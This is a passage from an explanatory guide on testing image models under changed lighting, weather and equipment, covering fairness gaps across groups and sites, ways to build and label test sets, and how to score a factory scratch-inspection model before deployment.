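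Body size mattered more in the simulation. The largest difference in recall (the share of pedestrians found) between body sizes fell from 9.5 percentage points in clear air to 5.0 in the thickest fog, again while detection got worse for everyone. Body size made no difference for pedestrians close to the car, which supports the idea that detectors miss children because they take up few pixels.

### Brightness and face recognition

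A face recognition program turns each photograph into a list of numbers and uses these lists to score how similar two photographs are. If two photographs of the same person score below a chosen threshold, the program wrongly rejects the match, which can stop that person from getting through a passport gate.

Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025), in *Lights, Camera, Matching*, compared same-person scores for white and African American women in a collection of police mugshots. They left out men because beards complicate the comparison. The white women had the lower scores. To measure the distance between the two groups' scores, the researchers used d′ (read "d-prime"), which in its usual form is:

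d′ = (difference between the two averages) ÷ √((variance of group 1 + variance of group 2) ÷ 2)

A d′ of 0 means the averages are equal, and a d′ of 1 means they are one typical spread apart. The published figures imply a starting value of about 0.52. At that value, if the scores follow bell curves, a random pair of photographs from the higher-scoring group outscores a random pair from the other group 64% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

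Pangelinan and colleagues then selected pairs of photographs in three ways:

- When they kept the 1,000 pairs from each group whose two photographs were closest in median facial brightness, d′ fell by 46.8%.
- They also sorted photographs by the number of peaks in the distribution of brightness over the skin. A single peak usually meant bad lighting. In 40% of the white women's single-peak photographs, at least a quarter of the skin was nearly pure white. Excluding every single-peak photograph, and requiring at least one photograph with several peaks in each pair, cut d′ by 57.6%.
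- Matching the full brightness distributions of well-lit pairs across the two groups cut it by 30.6%.

The largest reduction lowers d′ to about 0.22, or 56% in the random comparison. Average scores rose for both groups in all three experiments, so the smaller gap did not come from one group doing worse.

The experiment can't show that bad lighting caused 57.6% of the gap, because the researchers chose photographs rather than relighting anyone. Pairs with similar brightness may also be more likely to come from the same police station or the same month, and either alone could raise the scores. Photographing the same women under several lamps would be a much better test of cause. The study also used only one recognition program, and d′ compares whole distributions, whereas errors happen near the threshold.

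Pangelinan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which same-person scores tend to be better for African Americans, but scores for pairs of different people tend to be better for white people. So a system could wrongly reject white travellers more often and wrongly match Black suspects more often. Balancing brightness for same-person pairs addresses only the wrongful rejections, not the wrongful matches that matter for policing.

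### Fairness at a new hospital

The examples so far have involved a change in light or weather. When a model moves to a new hospital, the patients, scanners and labelling practices may all change at once.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on five other collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. For all 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic attribute, the models that were most accurate in Boston also tended to be the most accurate elsewhere. Fairness did not transfer as reliably. The correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was negative in 5 of the 16 combinations and only weakly positive in 3 more. It was 0.98 for age gaps in detecting fluid around the lungs, but −0.50 for gaps by sex and race in detecting a collapsed lung,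 where the models that looked fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere.

A simple identity explains how this can happen:

new gap = home gap + (rise in group 1's error rate) − (rise in group 2's error rate)

Testing a model only where it was trained measures the gap in error rates between groups there, but not how that gap changes elsewhere. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained in California to identify X-rays with no sign of disease. In California, the rates at which it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men differed by only 0.1 percentage points. In Boston, the rate was 3.9 points higher for women and 0.8 points higher for men, widening the gap to 3.2 points.

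Part of the problem is that models can use demographic information as a shortcut. The researchers could recover patients' age, sex and race from the models' internal features, and models that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps between groups at the original hospital. Training methods that correct for the shortcut closed the gaps in Boston with little loss of accuracy, but the improvement often did not carry over to other hospitals. When a team has no data from the new hospital, choosing the model whose features contain the least demographic information worked better, on average over 42 settings, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital. The team still can't know how large the gap will be at the new hospital without testing the model there.

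*Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (Schrouff, Harris and colleagues, 2022) explains why a fix may or may not transfer. Suppose a new clinic has more elderly patients, but patients of a given age have the same diseases and produce the same kinds of images as before. The error rate for each age group and the gap between groups then stay the same, so a correction made at the original clinic should still work. More exactly, the gap in error rates among people with the same diagnosis stays the same if P(X | Y, A) is unchanged, where X is the image, Y the diagnosis and A the demographic group. If a new camera changes how a given disease looks in older patients, that condition fails and the original correction is no longer guaranteed to work.

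A model for skin conditions was trained on 12,024 American cases, and its accuracy differed by at most 1.05 percentage points between age groups. On 1,843 cases from Colombia, the difference was 12.86 points. Statistical tests showed that the Colombian patients were older, that three conditions differed in frequency even after adjusting for age and sex, and that the images differed even among comparable patients with the same diagnosis. No single adjustment could have corrected for all of these shifts.

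Schrouff and colleagues then tested a correction on a model that predicts long stays in intensive care from health records, not images. In general units, the correction cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 7 points to 0.8. In cardiac units, which were new to the model, it raised the gap from about 7 points to 11.4. Before the correction, the model's predictions for patients aged 45 to 64 were among its least accurate in general units but among its more accurate in cardiac units. A correction that helped these patients in general units was therefore likely to widen the gap in cardiac units.

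Some newer training methods are designed to stay fair in settings the model has never encountered, but they don't guarantee fairness. *Face4FairShifts* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them on 100,000 faces in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches), keeping one style out of training at a time. FEDORA, one of the best, predicted whether a face was elderly with 82.2% accuracy, compared with 92.4% on FairFace, an older dataset. Its fairness gap between men and women was 0.132, compared with 0.102 on FairFace. The change in style may not account for the whole difference because the datasets differ, and cartoons are a poor substitute for real conditions such as dark streets.

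### Measuring skin tone from photographs

To measure how error rates differ by skin tone, someone first has to sort people into groups, usually with only the photograph as evidence. A pixel's brightness is roughly the light falling on the skin multiplied by the share the skin reflects. Skin that reflects 60% of 50 units of light looks as bright as skin that reflects 30% of 100 units, so brightness alone can't show which skin is darker.

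The usual automatic measure, the Individual Typology Angle (ITA), inherits this problem. It uses two numbers from a standard colour scale, lightness (L\*, from 0 for black to 100 for white) and the balance of yellow against blue (b\*):

ITA = arctan((L\* − 50) ÷ b\*), in degrees

*TrustSkin* (Cabanas, Pedro and Mery, 2025) groups skin tones by individual typology angle (ITA): light above 55°, medium from 30° to 55°, and dark below 30°. A person whose skin has an L\* of 70 and a b\* of 18 has an ITA of 48°, which is medium. If the light halves and the camera settings stay the same, L\* falls to about 52 and b\* to about 14. The ITA drops to 9°, which moves the same person into the dark group.

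Cabanas and colleagues propose using lightness together with hue, which is arctan(b\* ÷ a\*), where a\* is the balance of red against green. Halving the light shrinks a\* and b\* by the same factor, so hue doesn't change. But their method still assigns most people by lightness, with cut-offs at 67 and 37. The person in the example would still be misclassified, moving from light to medium, though the error would be smaller.

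The choice of skin-tone measure can change the result of a fairness test. Cabanas and colleagues applied two such measures to the same predictions from a program that names the emotion in a face. In the dark-skinned group, 83% of the program's "surprise" answers were right when they grouped people by ITA, and 12% when they grouped them by lightness and hue. Only 52 of the 2,864 test images fell into the dark group under lightness and hue, so a few faces could account for much of the difference.

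Correcting for lighting is difficult. In *True to Tone*, Schneider, Menezes and colleagues (2026) tested four methods of reading skin colour from 827 portraits. Two of the methods estimated the lighting and removed it. When they applied the colours to virtual faces and compared the results with the photographs, the colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. They also warn that software often mistakes dark skin for lighter skin in dim light, which is the opposite of the error in the ITA example.

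Mislabelling people's skin tone can hide a real gap in how often a detector misses them. Suppose a detector misses dark-skinned people 10 points more often than light-skinned people at night, the two groups are equally large, and poor light causes 20% of each group to be labelled as the other. The measured gap is then 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10, or 6 points. This might be one reason Pathiraja and colleagues found little difference in dimly lit photographs. Mislabelling can also create a gap where none exists. If people standing in shadow are labelled "dark-skinned" and the detector misses people in shadow more often, it will seem to miss dark-skinned people more often. Recording each person's skin tone once, in controlled light, and using that label for every later photograph would avoid both errors, but this isn't possible for strangers in street scenes.

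Testing by broad group can miss problems even when the labels are correct. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) found that people with less common skin tones risked less accurate classification even within a majority group, and that accuracy generally rose with the number of training images of similar skin.

### Whether the image or the model is at fault

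A team that finds a gap may argue that its model treats equally good images equally and that one group has worse images. That can be part of the explanation, since children take up fewer pixels and overexposure erased detail from many of the white women's mugshots. Pfohl and colleagues show that even the best possible model will usually score differently on groups whose data differ, so a gap alone does not prove that a model is defective. A model can also score equally across groups and still be unfair, particularly if the test data misrepresent the people it will be used on.

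But the reply matters much less to the people the system misses. The manufacturer supplies a car's camera, exposure settings and detector, and a child the car fails to detect is in the same danger whichever part is responsible. Poor image quality may itself result from a design choice, such as automatic exposure that suits some faces better than others. A team that compares only images of equal quality leaves that harm out of its results.

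The comparison still helps find a remedy. If the gap disappears among equally good images, retraining the model may achieve less than better lamps or a different exposure. Pangelinan and colleagues recommend controlling the light for passport and driving-licence photographs, where someone can ask the subject to sit still under a lamp. Carmakers cannot ask this of pedestrians, so they may need a more sensitive camera or a lower speed at night. The team therefore needs to measure both the gap people experience in each condition and the gap that remains at equal image quality.

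## How to build a test set for extreme conditions

To score a model separately in each condition, a team needs enough images from each, and a random sample will include few from the rare conditions. The team therefore has to decide which conditions matter, obtain images for each, label them and keep them out of training. The example here is the factory that tightened its scratch limit. A camera above a conveyor belt photographs steel plates, and a model labels each plate "defect" if it has a scratch longer than one millimetre and "pass" otherwise.

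### Operating conditions, factors and levels

The plan begins with a written statement of the operating conditions. The factory's might read: "Plates from suppliers A and B, within 10° of straight, lit by hall lamps at 300 to 600 lux, with some low sun from the west window, seen through a lens that staff wipe every week." (Lux measures the light falling on a surface, and a well-lit office has about 500.) The figures should come from a light meter left beside the belt and from the people who work there, because engineers in another building may never have seen the evening sun on the belt.

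The team then lists the factors that can vary, usually under the headings of light, weather, camera, place and people. How much each factor matters depends on the deployment. Weather affects an indoor camera mainly through sunlight, and people appear only when a gloved hand enters the picture. A shop camera that counts customers would need a much longer list under "people", including skin tone, height, clothing and wheelchairs.

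| Factor | Usual level | Edge of the operating conditions | Beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp light at the belt | 600 lux | 300 lux | 100 lux, with most lamps out |
| Sun | None | Low sun from the side | A bright patch on the plate |
| Lens | Clean | A week of dust | An oily fingerprint |
| Camera | Current unit | Spare unit of the same model | Newer model |
| Steel | Supplier A, matt | Supplier B, shinier | Supplier C, polished |
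| Plate on the belt | Straight | Turned 10° | Partly under a glove |

The last column is there because lamps fail and purchasing departments change suppliers. A bad score in that column doesn't have to block the release, but the factory can use it to decide when to stop the line.

Each level of a condition should be a measurement where possible, such as "100 lux" rather than "dim", so that someone can set it up again next year. *Reproducing INP-Former* (2026) notes that in MVTec AD 2, a public collection of inspection photographs, the same condition name can mean a different lighting change for different products.

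Six factors at three levels each give 3⁶ = 729 test cells, which is too many to photograph. If the team changes one factor at a time and leaves the rest at their usual level, it needs only 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 cells. These measure the effect of each factor alone, but not of factors combined. For example, the model may detect scratches normally with a dusty lens at 600 lux or a clean lens at 300 lux, but miss every scratch with a dusty lens at 300 lux.

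Software testers have a cheaper way to catch such combinations. They choose cells so that every pair of levels occurs together at least once. The factory has 15 pairs of factors with 9 pairs of levels each, or 135 in all, and 12 well-chosen cells can cover them. When one of these cells fails, though, several things differ from the usual set-up and somebody has to find out which of them mattered. Using both designs takes at most 25 cells and gives the team a head start on that search. (The next section deals with how many images each cell needs.)

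### Four sources of images

| Source | Cost | Realism | Control | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software distortions of existing photographs | Very low | Low to moderate | Exact | Glare, reflections, detail the sensor never recorded |
| Physical capture of staged conditions | High | High | Good | Conditions that nobody thought of staging |
| Field data grouped by place or time | Moderate, but labels are expensive | Highest | Little | Rare events that did not happen during collection |
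| Simulated or generated scenes | Low per image after set-up | Uneven | Exact in simulators, looser in generators | Physical effects the software leaves out or gets wrong |

No source covers the whole plan, so most teams will need at least two.

### ImageNet-C and software distortions

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich made software distortions a standard test in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They applied 15 distortions, at five strengths each, to the validation pictures of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The distortions include several kinds of noise and blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Models at the time usually trained only on clean ImageNet pictures, so a good score meant that a model could handle distortions absent from its training.

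Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) challenge that interpretation in *LAION-C*, arguing that ImageNet-C distortions are no longer new to models trained on web images. They searched LAION-400M, a huge web image dataset, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of noise, blur and weather. They also compared datasets using FID, which increases as the features of two sets of images move apart. It was about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C, and about 70 between LAION and their replacement benchmark. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore show only that the model met the test distortions in training.

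### LAION-C

The replacement, LAION-C, has six distortions that hardly ever occur on the web. To check that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large web-trained model on 336,000 images with these distortions. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
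| Mosaic | Rebuilds it from small pictures of similar colour | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws it as bent vertical line segments | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of it sideways and displaces the colours | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 88.2 | 97.8 |
| Geometric shapes | Covers it with squares, circles and stars | 64.4 | 89.8 |
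| Stickers | Pastes patches of other images over it | 24.6 | 67.4 |

Each of the six distortions comes in five strengths. With 273 pictures in each of 16 classes, such as "boat" and "dog", that makes 131,040 test images. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models on them, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample. Average accuracy stayed near or above 60% on ImageNet-C even at the greatest strength, but it fell much more steeply on LAION-C, where the models also differed more.

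Nineteen students did the same task in a darkened laboratory, completing 11,400 trials in total. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and 2 seconds to click on a class, and they earned a bonus for good scores. The best models roughly matched the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, although people still did better at the strongest level of vertical lines. The best models did much better on the other three distortions. A few years earlier, people had easily outperformed models in such experiments.

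The comparison somewhat favours the models, because it takes the best of a large field in each condition but the best of only 19 people. That doesn't fully explain the wide gap on stickers, shapes and checkerboards. The models also made different mistakes from people. Agreement between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 means that two observers share errors no more than chance predicts and 1 means that they fail on exactly the same pictures. A factory therefore can't pick out the hard test photographs by eye and leave out the rest.

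The evidence from LAION-C is also partly circular. Li and colleagues treat difficulty as one sign that the images are new to the models, but they tuned the strongest level until either people or a standard model could only guess. Low scores at that level therefore partly reflect how much of the picture is gone. The main argument still holds, because the further training shows that plenty of usable information remains on average, and the FID result doesn't depend on difficulty.

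The argument matters less to the factory than to a researcher. Li and colleagues advise against training on LAION-C because they want to know how a model handles distortions it wasn't trained on. The factory wants a model that works with a dusty lens, and it helps if the model has already learned from other dusty photographs.

### Whether artificial distortions predict failures in real fog and glare

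Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on. All the models had trained on the same street photographs. They scored each model on the 15 ImageNet-C distortions at medium strength, and again on ACDC, a set of real street photographs taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. They then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores across models, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none.

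| Artificial test | Real test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 distortions | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the first row that researchers can reliably compare models using artificial distortions instead of photographing bad weather. Earlier work supports this. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) reports that every technique that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on a set of 1,000 real blurry pictures. The choice of distortions also matters. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that selected sets of distortions predicted performance on natural test sets, such as one made of sketches, better than ImageNet-C did.

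The opposing view is that success on artificial changes often fails to carry over to real ones. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, cite models that withstand image distortions but not a change of dataset, and a training method that improved results on a standard vision dataset but consistently worsened them on satellite images. *Robust AD* likewise says that synthetic transformations often fail to capture the complexity of real variation in factories.

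The table supports both views, because they concern different decisions. An average over many distortions is decent evidence about which of several models is generally sturdier. But artificial fog is poor evidence about performance in real fog, since a correlation of 0.349 means it accounts for only about 12% of the variation in real-fog scores (0.349²). The brightness result is less surprising than it looks, because the ImageNet-C distortion makes pictures lighter, not darker. None of the 15 distortions imitates glare, so the study doesn't show whether artificial distortions predict failures in glare.

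Even a perfect correlation between artificial and real losses would not show that a model is safe to use. If three models lose 5, 10 and 15 points in artificial fog and 25, 30 and 35 points in real fog, the correlation is exactly 1, yet the artificial test understates every loss by 20 points. For the factory, software distortions are a good way to compare candidate models early and to check each new version overnight, but they can't supply the score for "low sun from the side".

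### Tests that model the camera's processing

One reason for the mismatch is that most software distorts the finished picture, whereas real noise enters at the camera's sensor and is then processed with the rest of the image. If the camera smooths its pictures, real noise ends up as soft blotches, while noise added afterwards leaves sharp, separate specks that the camera might never produce.

Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, therefore start from raw sensor data. They write the camera's processing as a function Φ that turns a raw reading x into a finished picture:

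v = Φ(x)

Φ is the chain of automatic steps described earlier, such as white balance and noise removal. Changing the settings of a step gives a new function Φ′, which represents another camera or a software update. Φ′(x) is the picture that the other or updated camera would have made from the same raw reading x. A test picture is called physically faithful if it equals Φ′(x) for some possible raw reading x. Adding noise to a finished picture v may produce a picture that no camera could have made from any possible raw reading.

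The researchers collected 1,488 raw readings from microscopes and drones and ran them through twelve versions of the image processing to produce 17,856 images. The processing steps are differentiable, which means a computer can calculate how a tiny change in each setting affects the model's error. The method can therefore also search for the settings that increase that error most. An engineer can then specify which cameras or settings to avoid.

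The method covers changes in image processing but, as Oala and colleagues say, not changes in the lens or the sensor. If the factory saves raw files, it can simulate a software update or a new white balance for every plate without changing anything on the production line. It still has to take images through a real lens to test the effects of dust, sun and the fingerprint.

### Photographing the conditions

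The most direct way to fill the cells is to take photographs under each condition. ImageNet-ES did this by varying the lamps and the exposure, and inspection researchers do the same with real products. *Visual Anomaly Detection under Complex View-Illumination Interplay* (2025) photographed each specimen 120 times, from many angles and under many lights, and deliberately kept the underexposed areas and bright reflections.

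Because the same objects appear in every condition, a change in the score comes from the condition and not from easier or harder objects. The factory could use 60 plates from each supplier, half of them scratched. The exception is steel, because a plate can't change supplier. That comparison has to use different plates, which makes it a little less reliable. Sixty plates in each of 25 cells make 1,500 photographs, or 25 hours of work at one a minute.

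Scratched plates may be the hardest part of the test set to collect. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) attributes the lack of good datasets in this field to the difficulty of getting defective items from production. The factory should start saving its rejects months before the test. If it still has too few, the team can scratch plates with a nail, but these scratches may be deeper and straighter than real ones.

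MVTec, a machine-vision company, built MVTec AD 2 along similar lines, with eight inspection scenarios and more than 8,000 images. Two of its test sets show the same scenes, one under regular lighting and the other under a mixture of familiar and new lighting. *SuperADD* (Roming, Lehnerer and colleagues, 2026) reports results on both sets for a method that marks defective pixels. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed and falsely marked pixels, was 57.4% under regular lighting and 54.4% under the mixture. The overall drop was small, but the score for drinks cans fell from 11.6% to 0.4%, while the score for rice rose slightly.

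Results separated by lighting condition are even more informative. *Reproducing INP-Former* compared two versions of another inspection model. Both got slightly better at telling defective items from good ones when images were overexposed, and worse when images were underexposed, by 2.6 and 4.0 points. Under one changed lamp set-up, the first version lost 5.1 points at that task and the second lost only 1.7, but at locating the defect, the first lost 4.3 points and the second lost 9.3. A factory choosing between them should therefore consider whether it needs to reject scratched plates or show workers where the scratches are.

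Staged tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include. For example, a team is unlikely to photograph condensation on the lens on the first cold Monday of the year unless it has already caused problems.

### Field data and WILDS

Pictures from normal use can contain such surprises. Koh and colleagues built WILDS in 2020 because the popular tests then relied on artificial changes or on jumps that rarely happen in practice, such as from cartoons to photographs. WILDS contains ten datasets, some of which aren't images, and every item belongs to a group such as a hospital, a camera or a region. One dataset has 203,029 wildlife photographs from 323 automatic cameras, and another has 455,954 tissue images from five hospitals.

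Grouping the data allows two kinds of test. The first leaves whole groups out of training, so the model is tested on hospitals or cameras it has never seen. The second uses only groups that appear in training but changes their proportions, as in the winter detector's mix of day and night. For this second kind, Koh and colleagues usually report performance on the worst group. A model that identified land use from satellite images was right 55.3% of the time in the Americas and 32.8% in Africa.

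WILDS does not show how often real shifts reduce performance, because Koh and colleagues included only datasets on which performance dropped substantially. They left out several where it didn't, including one on recognising objects from cars in different places. That's reasonable for a benchmark meant to drive research, but a team shouldn't assume that its own model will lose as much performance, or any.

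The factory can group its photographs by camera, supplier batch and week, and hold out whole groups. (A later section covers tests ordered by time.) Several things change at once between groups, so if the model does badly on one week's photographs, the team can't tell from the score alone which change was responsible. Rare events may also be missing from the photographs. If the lamps fail at random, twice a year on average, there is a 61% chance that three months of photographs include no failure.

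WILDS is still a useful example of how to split data, but newer benchmarks test current systems better. Its images have been public for years, so it is hard to rule out that a web-trained model has seen some of them. The newer benchmarks also match particular jobs more closely. *Robust AD*, for example, includes real changes of lighting, position and background in factories.

### Simulated and generated scenes

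Driving and robotics researchers rely heavily on artificial scenes because real tests can hurt people. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) reviews 110 studies of rare driving situations. It describes real-world collection as risky, costly, slow and still insufficient to cover the rare cases. It also lists limitations of simulation, including unrealistic scenes, results that are hard to reproduce and a gap between simulated and real data.

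A simulator renders images from a three-dimensional model of the scene, so the position of every object is known and testers can repeat a scene with only one thing changed. *FogDrive* (2026) does this for traffic at three calibrated fog densities, and advises users to confirm any result on real measurements. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) asked people to rate how natural its simulated road scenes looked. Simulated images averaged 3.89 and real ones 3.98. These ratings suggest that the simulated scenes look realistic, but a lane detector can still make different errors on them than on real scenes.

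Robot tests can also vary when a condition changes, which tests on still photographs leave out. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 robot-control models on simulated tasks, with 22 kinds of change made before the robot started and 20 made while it worked. People reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds and removed those that had become impossible. The average success rate fell by 26.5 percentage points when the change came during the task and by about 32 points when it came before. One model succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the camera changed beforehand and in 60.8% when it changed midway. The factory's test set should likewise include a lamp failing halfway through a shift, particularly if the factory's software adjusts itself to recent pictures.

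A generative model instead takes a real photograph and an instruction such as "add heavy rain" and produces an altered picture. Ruck, Vautravers and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images*, used 40 clear-day driving photographs to compare four generative models with two older libraries that apply fixed rules. Three vision-language models judged whether each result looked real and kept the scene intact. They accepted 94.8% of pictures from the best generator, Alibaba's Qwen, and 26.3% from the better library. For night scenes, the libraries' acceptance rates were 15.8% and 12.5%. The libraries did tolerably only in fog, which is largely a loss of contrast, with rates of 62% and 64%.

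The judges' reason for rejecting a picture from the better library was almost always that it looked artificial. For pictures from Qwen or OpenAI, it was usually that the content of the scene had changed. An artificial look is easy to spot, but if an edit removes a pedestrian, the picture still looks convincing and its label is wrong, so the test counts a correct answer as an error.

The acceptance rates should also be read with some caution. One judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, accepted 99.4% of real bad-weather photographs but only 43.8% of the artificial ones, so it detected differences that the other two missed. Ruck and colleagues also measured only realism, and did not test whether a driving model fails on generated rain as it does on real rain.

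A later paper, *RealWeather* (Ning, Wang and colleagues, 2026), converts sunny driving videos into rain or snow, including tyre spray and the sweep of the wipers, and tries to keep the rest of the scene unchanged. Its training rewards the model for leaving lane markings, pedestrians and vehicles where they were, because altered lanes or vehicles would make the original labels useless. But this reward is calculated while the model is reproducing the original weather, since a storm hides objects and makes the comparison unreliable, so anyone who tests on the stormy version still has to check its labels.

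Night is the hardest condition to fake, partly because image models make mistakes with lighting. In *Do Image Editing Models Understand Lighting?*, Küchler, Feiden and colleagues (2026) used about 1,000 pairs of indoor photographs, with a lamp on in one and off in the other, to test how well six image-editing models could switch the lamp. The best came very close to the real photographs, but all made more errors in areas that the lamp lit weakly. *Shedding Light* (2026) concludes that current generators favour plausible-looking light over physically correct light. *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (2026) found its edited street scenes more realistic than earlier artificial ones in most weather, but less realistic at night than one older set.

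For the factory, the danger is that a generator asked to dim the hall may smooth away a faint scratch or draw a new one, and either would change the right answer. The team could spend an afternoon photographing a few cells, generating the same cells, and comparing the model's errors plate by plate. If the errors match, generated pictures can extend the test to nearby levels.

### Labelling the test images

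Somebody should measure each scratch once, under a magnifier and in good light, and use that measurement to label every photograph of the plate. Labelling from the test photographs would put errors in the ground truth, because a person who can't see a scratch in a photograph taken at 100 lux will write "pass". For field data, somebody has to take a sample of plates off the belt and measure them.

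Some photographs will not show a scratch that is on the plate. The team should keep them and label them "defect", because the customer would still receive a scratched plate. The team should also note that a person could not see the scratch in the photograph.

Every label also needs the date of the rule used to assign it, since the factory has already changed its limit once. If the file records the length in millimetres, the team can recompute the label whenever the limit changes.

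### Keeping the test images out of training

A test set loses its value when information from it leaks into the model. The simplest way to cause a leak is to split the data by photograph instead of by plate. If plate 17 is in the training set at 600 lux and in the test set at 300 lux, the model can recognise the plate. All photographs of a plate, and any distorted or generated copies of them, therefore belong on the same side of the split.

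Tuning on the test set is harder to notice. Roming and colleagues point out that SuperAD, the method they built on, used the alarm thresholds that scored best on the labelled test data. They set theirs from defect-free training photographs instead. A team that tries forty versions of a model and keeps the one with the best test score has also partly fitted the model to the test. MVTec guards against this by publishing the images in the second part of its test set without the answers, so entrants must send their results to a server for scoring. The factory can do the same on a small scale by giving a third of its plates to someone outside the project, who runs the model on them once before release.

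The team does not control which images a large pretrained model was trained on, and these may include the test images. New photographs of the factory's own plates guard against this better than any public benchmark, provided that nobody uploads them to a service that trains on customers' data.

The factory should still train on difficult conditions, using dusty and dim photographs of other plates. But it should keep one or two conditions, such as the fingerprint, out of training so that the test includes something new to the model. In LAION-C, further training on the exact distortions used in the test raised the score on vertical lines from 51.2% to 93.6%, so the test no longer measured how the model handles unexpected conditions.

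### From a plan to a checklist

The last step is to write a testable hypothesis for each cell. *Vision Checklist* (Du, Legastelois and colleagues, 2022) proposes a tool for this. The tool cuts an image into patches and rotates, covers, blurs or shuffles some of them, either at random or only in the centre or at the edges. Other tests swap the background, such as by putting a land bird over water. Each test follows a template with a stated hypothesis, such as "if we rotate p% of the patches, q% of the images keep their label", and the results go into the model's documentation.

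Some of these operations, such as shuffling patches, do not resemble anything that happens to plates on a conveyor belt, though covering patches is a fair imitation of a glove. The stated hypothesis is more valuable than the operations because the team must decide in advance whether the correct label stays the same after the change. The hypothesis should refer to the correct label as well as the model's prediction, since a model that predicts "pass" for every plate will give the same prediction under any distortion, even when it is wrong.

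The factory's checklist could look like this, with the pass marks left for the scoring stage:

| Factor | How the team obtains the images | Statement to test |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp light | Switches lamps off after the shift | At 300 lux, the model still finds q% of scratched plates |
| Sun | Works on sunny evenings, and adds a spotlight for the bright patch | Low sun raises false alarms by no more than q points |
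| Lens | Leaves the lens for a week, then smears a clear filter in front of it | With a week of dust, the model still finds q% of scratched plates |
| Camera | Mounts the spare and a borrowed newer model, and reprocesses raw files | The spare unit gives the correct label for q% of plates |
| Steel | Orders samples, scratched and unscratched, from all three suppliers | Error rates for suppliers A and B differ by no more than q points |
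| Plate on the belt | Turns plates by hand, and lays a glove over some | If a glove covers the scratch, the system asks for another photograph |

The last statement tests the whole system, because the correct label for a hidden scratch is "defect" and no classifier could know that from the picture. The model can answer only "pass" or "defect". Writing the checklist has shown, before anyone has taken a photograph, that the factory also needs it to answer "can't tell".

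## How to score the tests and decide whether to deploy

Once the factory has run its model on the test photographs, it has a score for each test cell and must decide whether to put the model on the line. It can summarise the scores in several ways, and the choice can change which model ranks highest.

### What to measure in each cell

The basic score is accuracy, which combines two different mistakes. Half of the factory's test plates have scratches, so a model can score 95% by missing 10% of the scratched plates or by rejecting 10% of the good ones. On a line that carries 10,000 plates a day, 100 of them scratched, the first model lets 10 bad plates through and the second throws away 990 good ones. The factory should report the two error rates separately.

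Accuracy can also exaggerate differences between groups. In *meval*, Sutariya and Petersen (2025) tested a skin-cancer classifier and found that its accuracy differed significantly between groups of patients, apparently because cancer was more common in some groups. They found no significant difference in AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random malignant image as more suspicious than a random benign one. AUROC does not depend on how common cancer is.

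### Drop, worst cell and effective robustness

The drop is the in-distribution accuracy minus the accuracy in a harder cell. Worst-cell accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any cell. Effective robustness, which Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, introduced, compares a model with others of similar ordinary accuracy:

effective robustness = accuracy under shift − β(in-distribution accuracy)

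Here β is a curve that gives the usual accuracy under shift, at a given in-distribution score, for models not specially trained for robustness. Taori and colleagues fitted it to 78 standard ImageNet classifiers. On three of four new photo collections, it explained at least 95% of the variation among those models.

Suppose the factory is choosing between models A and B and has trained a dozen ordinary models to estimate the curve. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

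| Score | Model A | Model B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual conditions | 80 | 96 | B |
| 300 lux | 78 | 94 | B |
| Dusty lens | 77 | 92 | B |
| Low sun | 76 | 72 | A |
| Average of the three harder cells | 77 | 86 | B |
| Average drop | 3 | 10 | A |
| Worst cell | 76 | 72 | A |
| Average that the curve predicts | 78 | 84 | – |
| Effective robustness | −1 | +2 | B |

Model A finds only deep scratches, which stay visible through a dusty lens, so it loses little when conditions get worse. Model B also finds fine scratches in good light, but low sun hides many of them. Ordinary models that score 80% in usual conditions reach 78% in the harder cells, so A's small drop is not unusual.

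No single summary score is enough to choose between the models. B scores 15 or 16 points higher in every condition except low sun, so if the factory can hang a blind over the west window, it should probably deploy B. If it can't, neither model looks good enough for sunny evenings.

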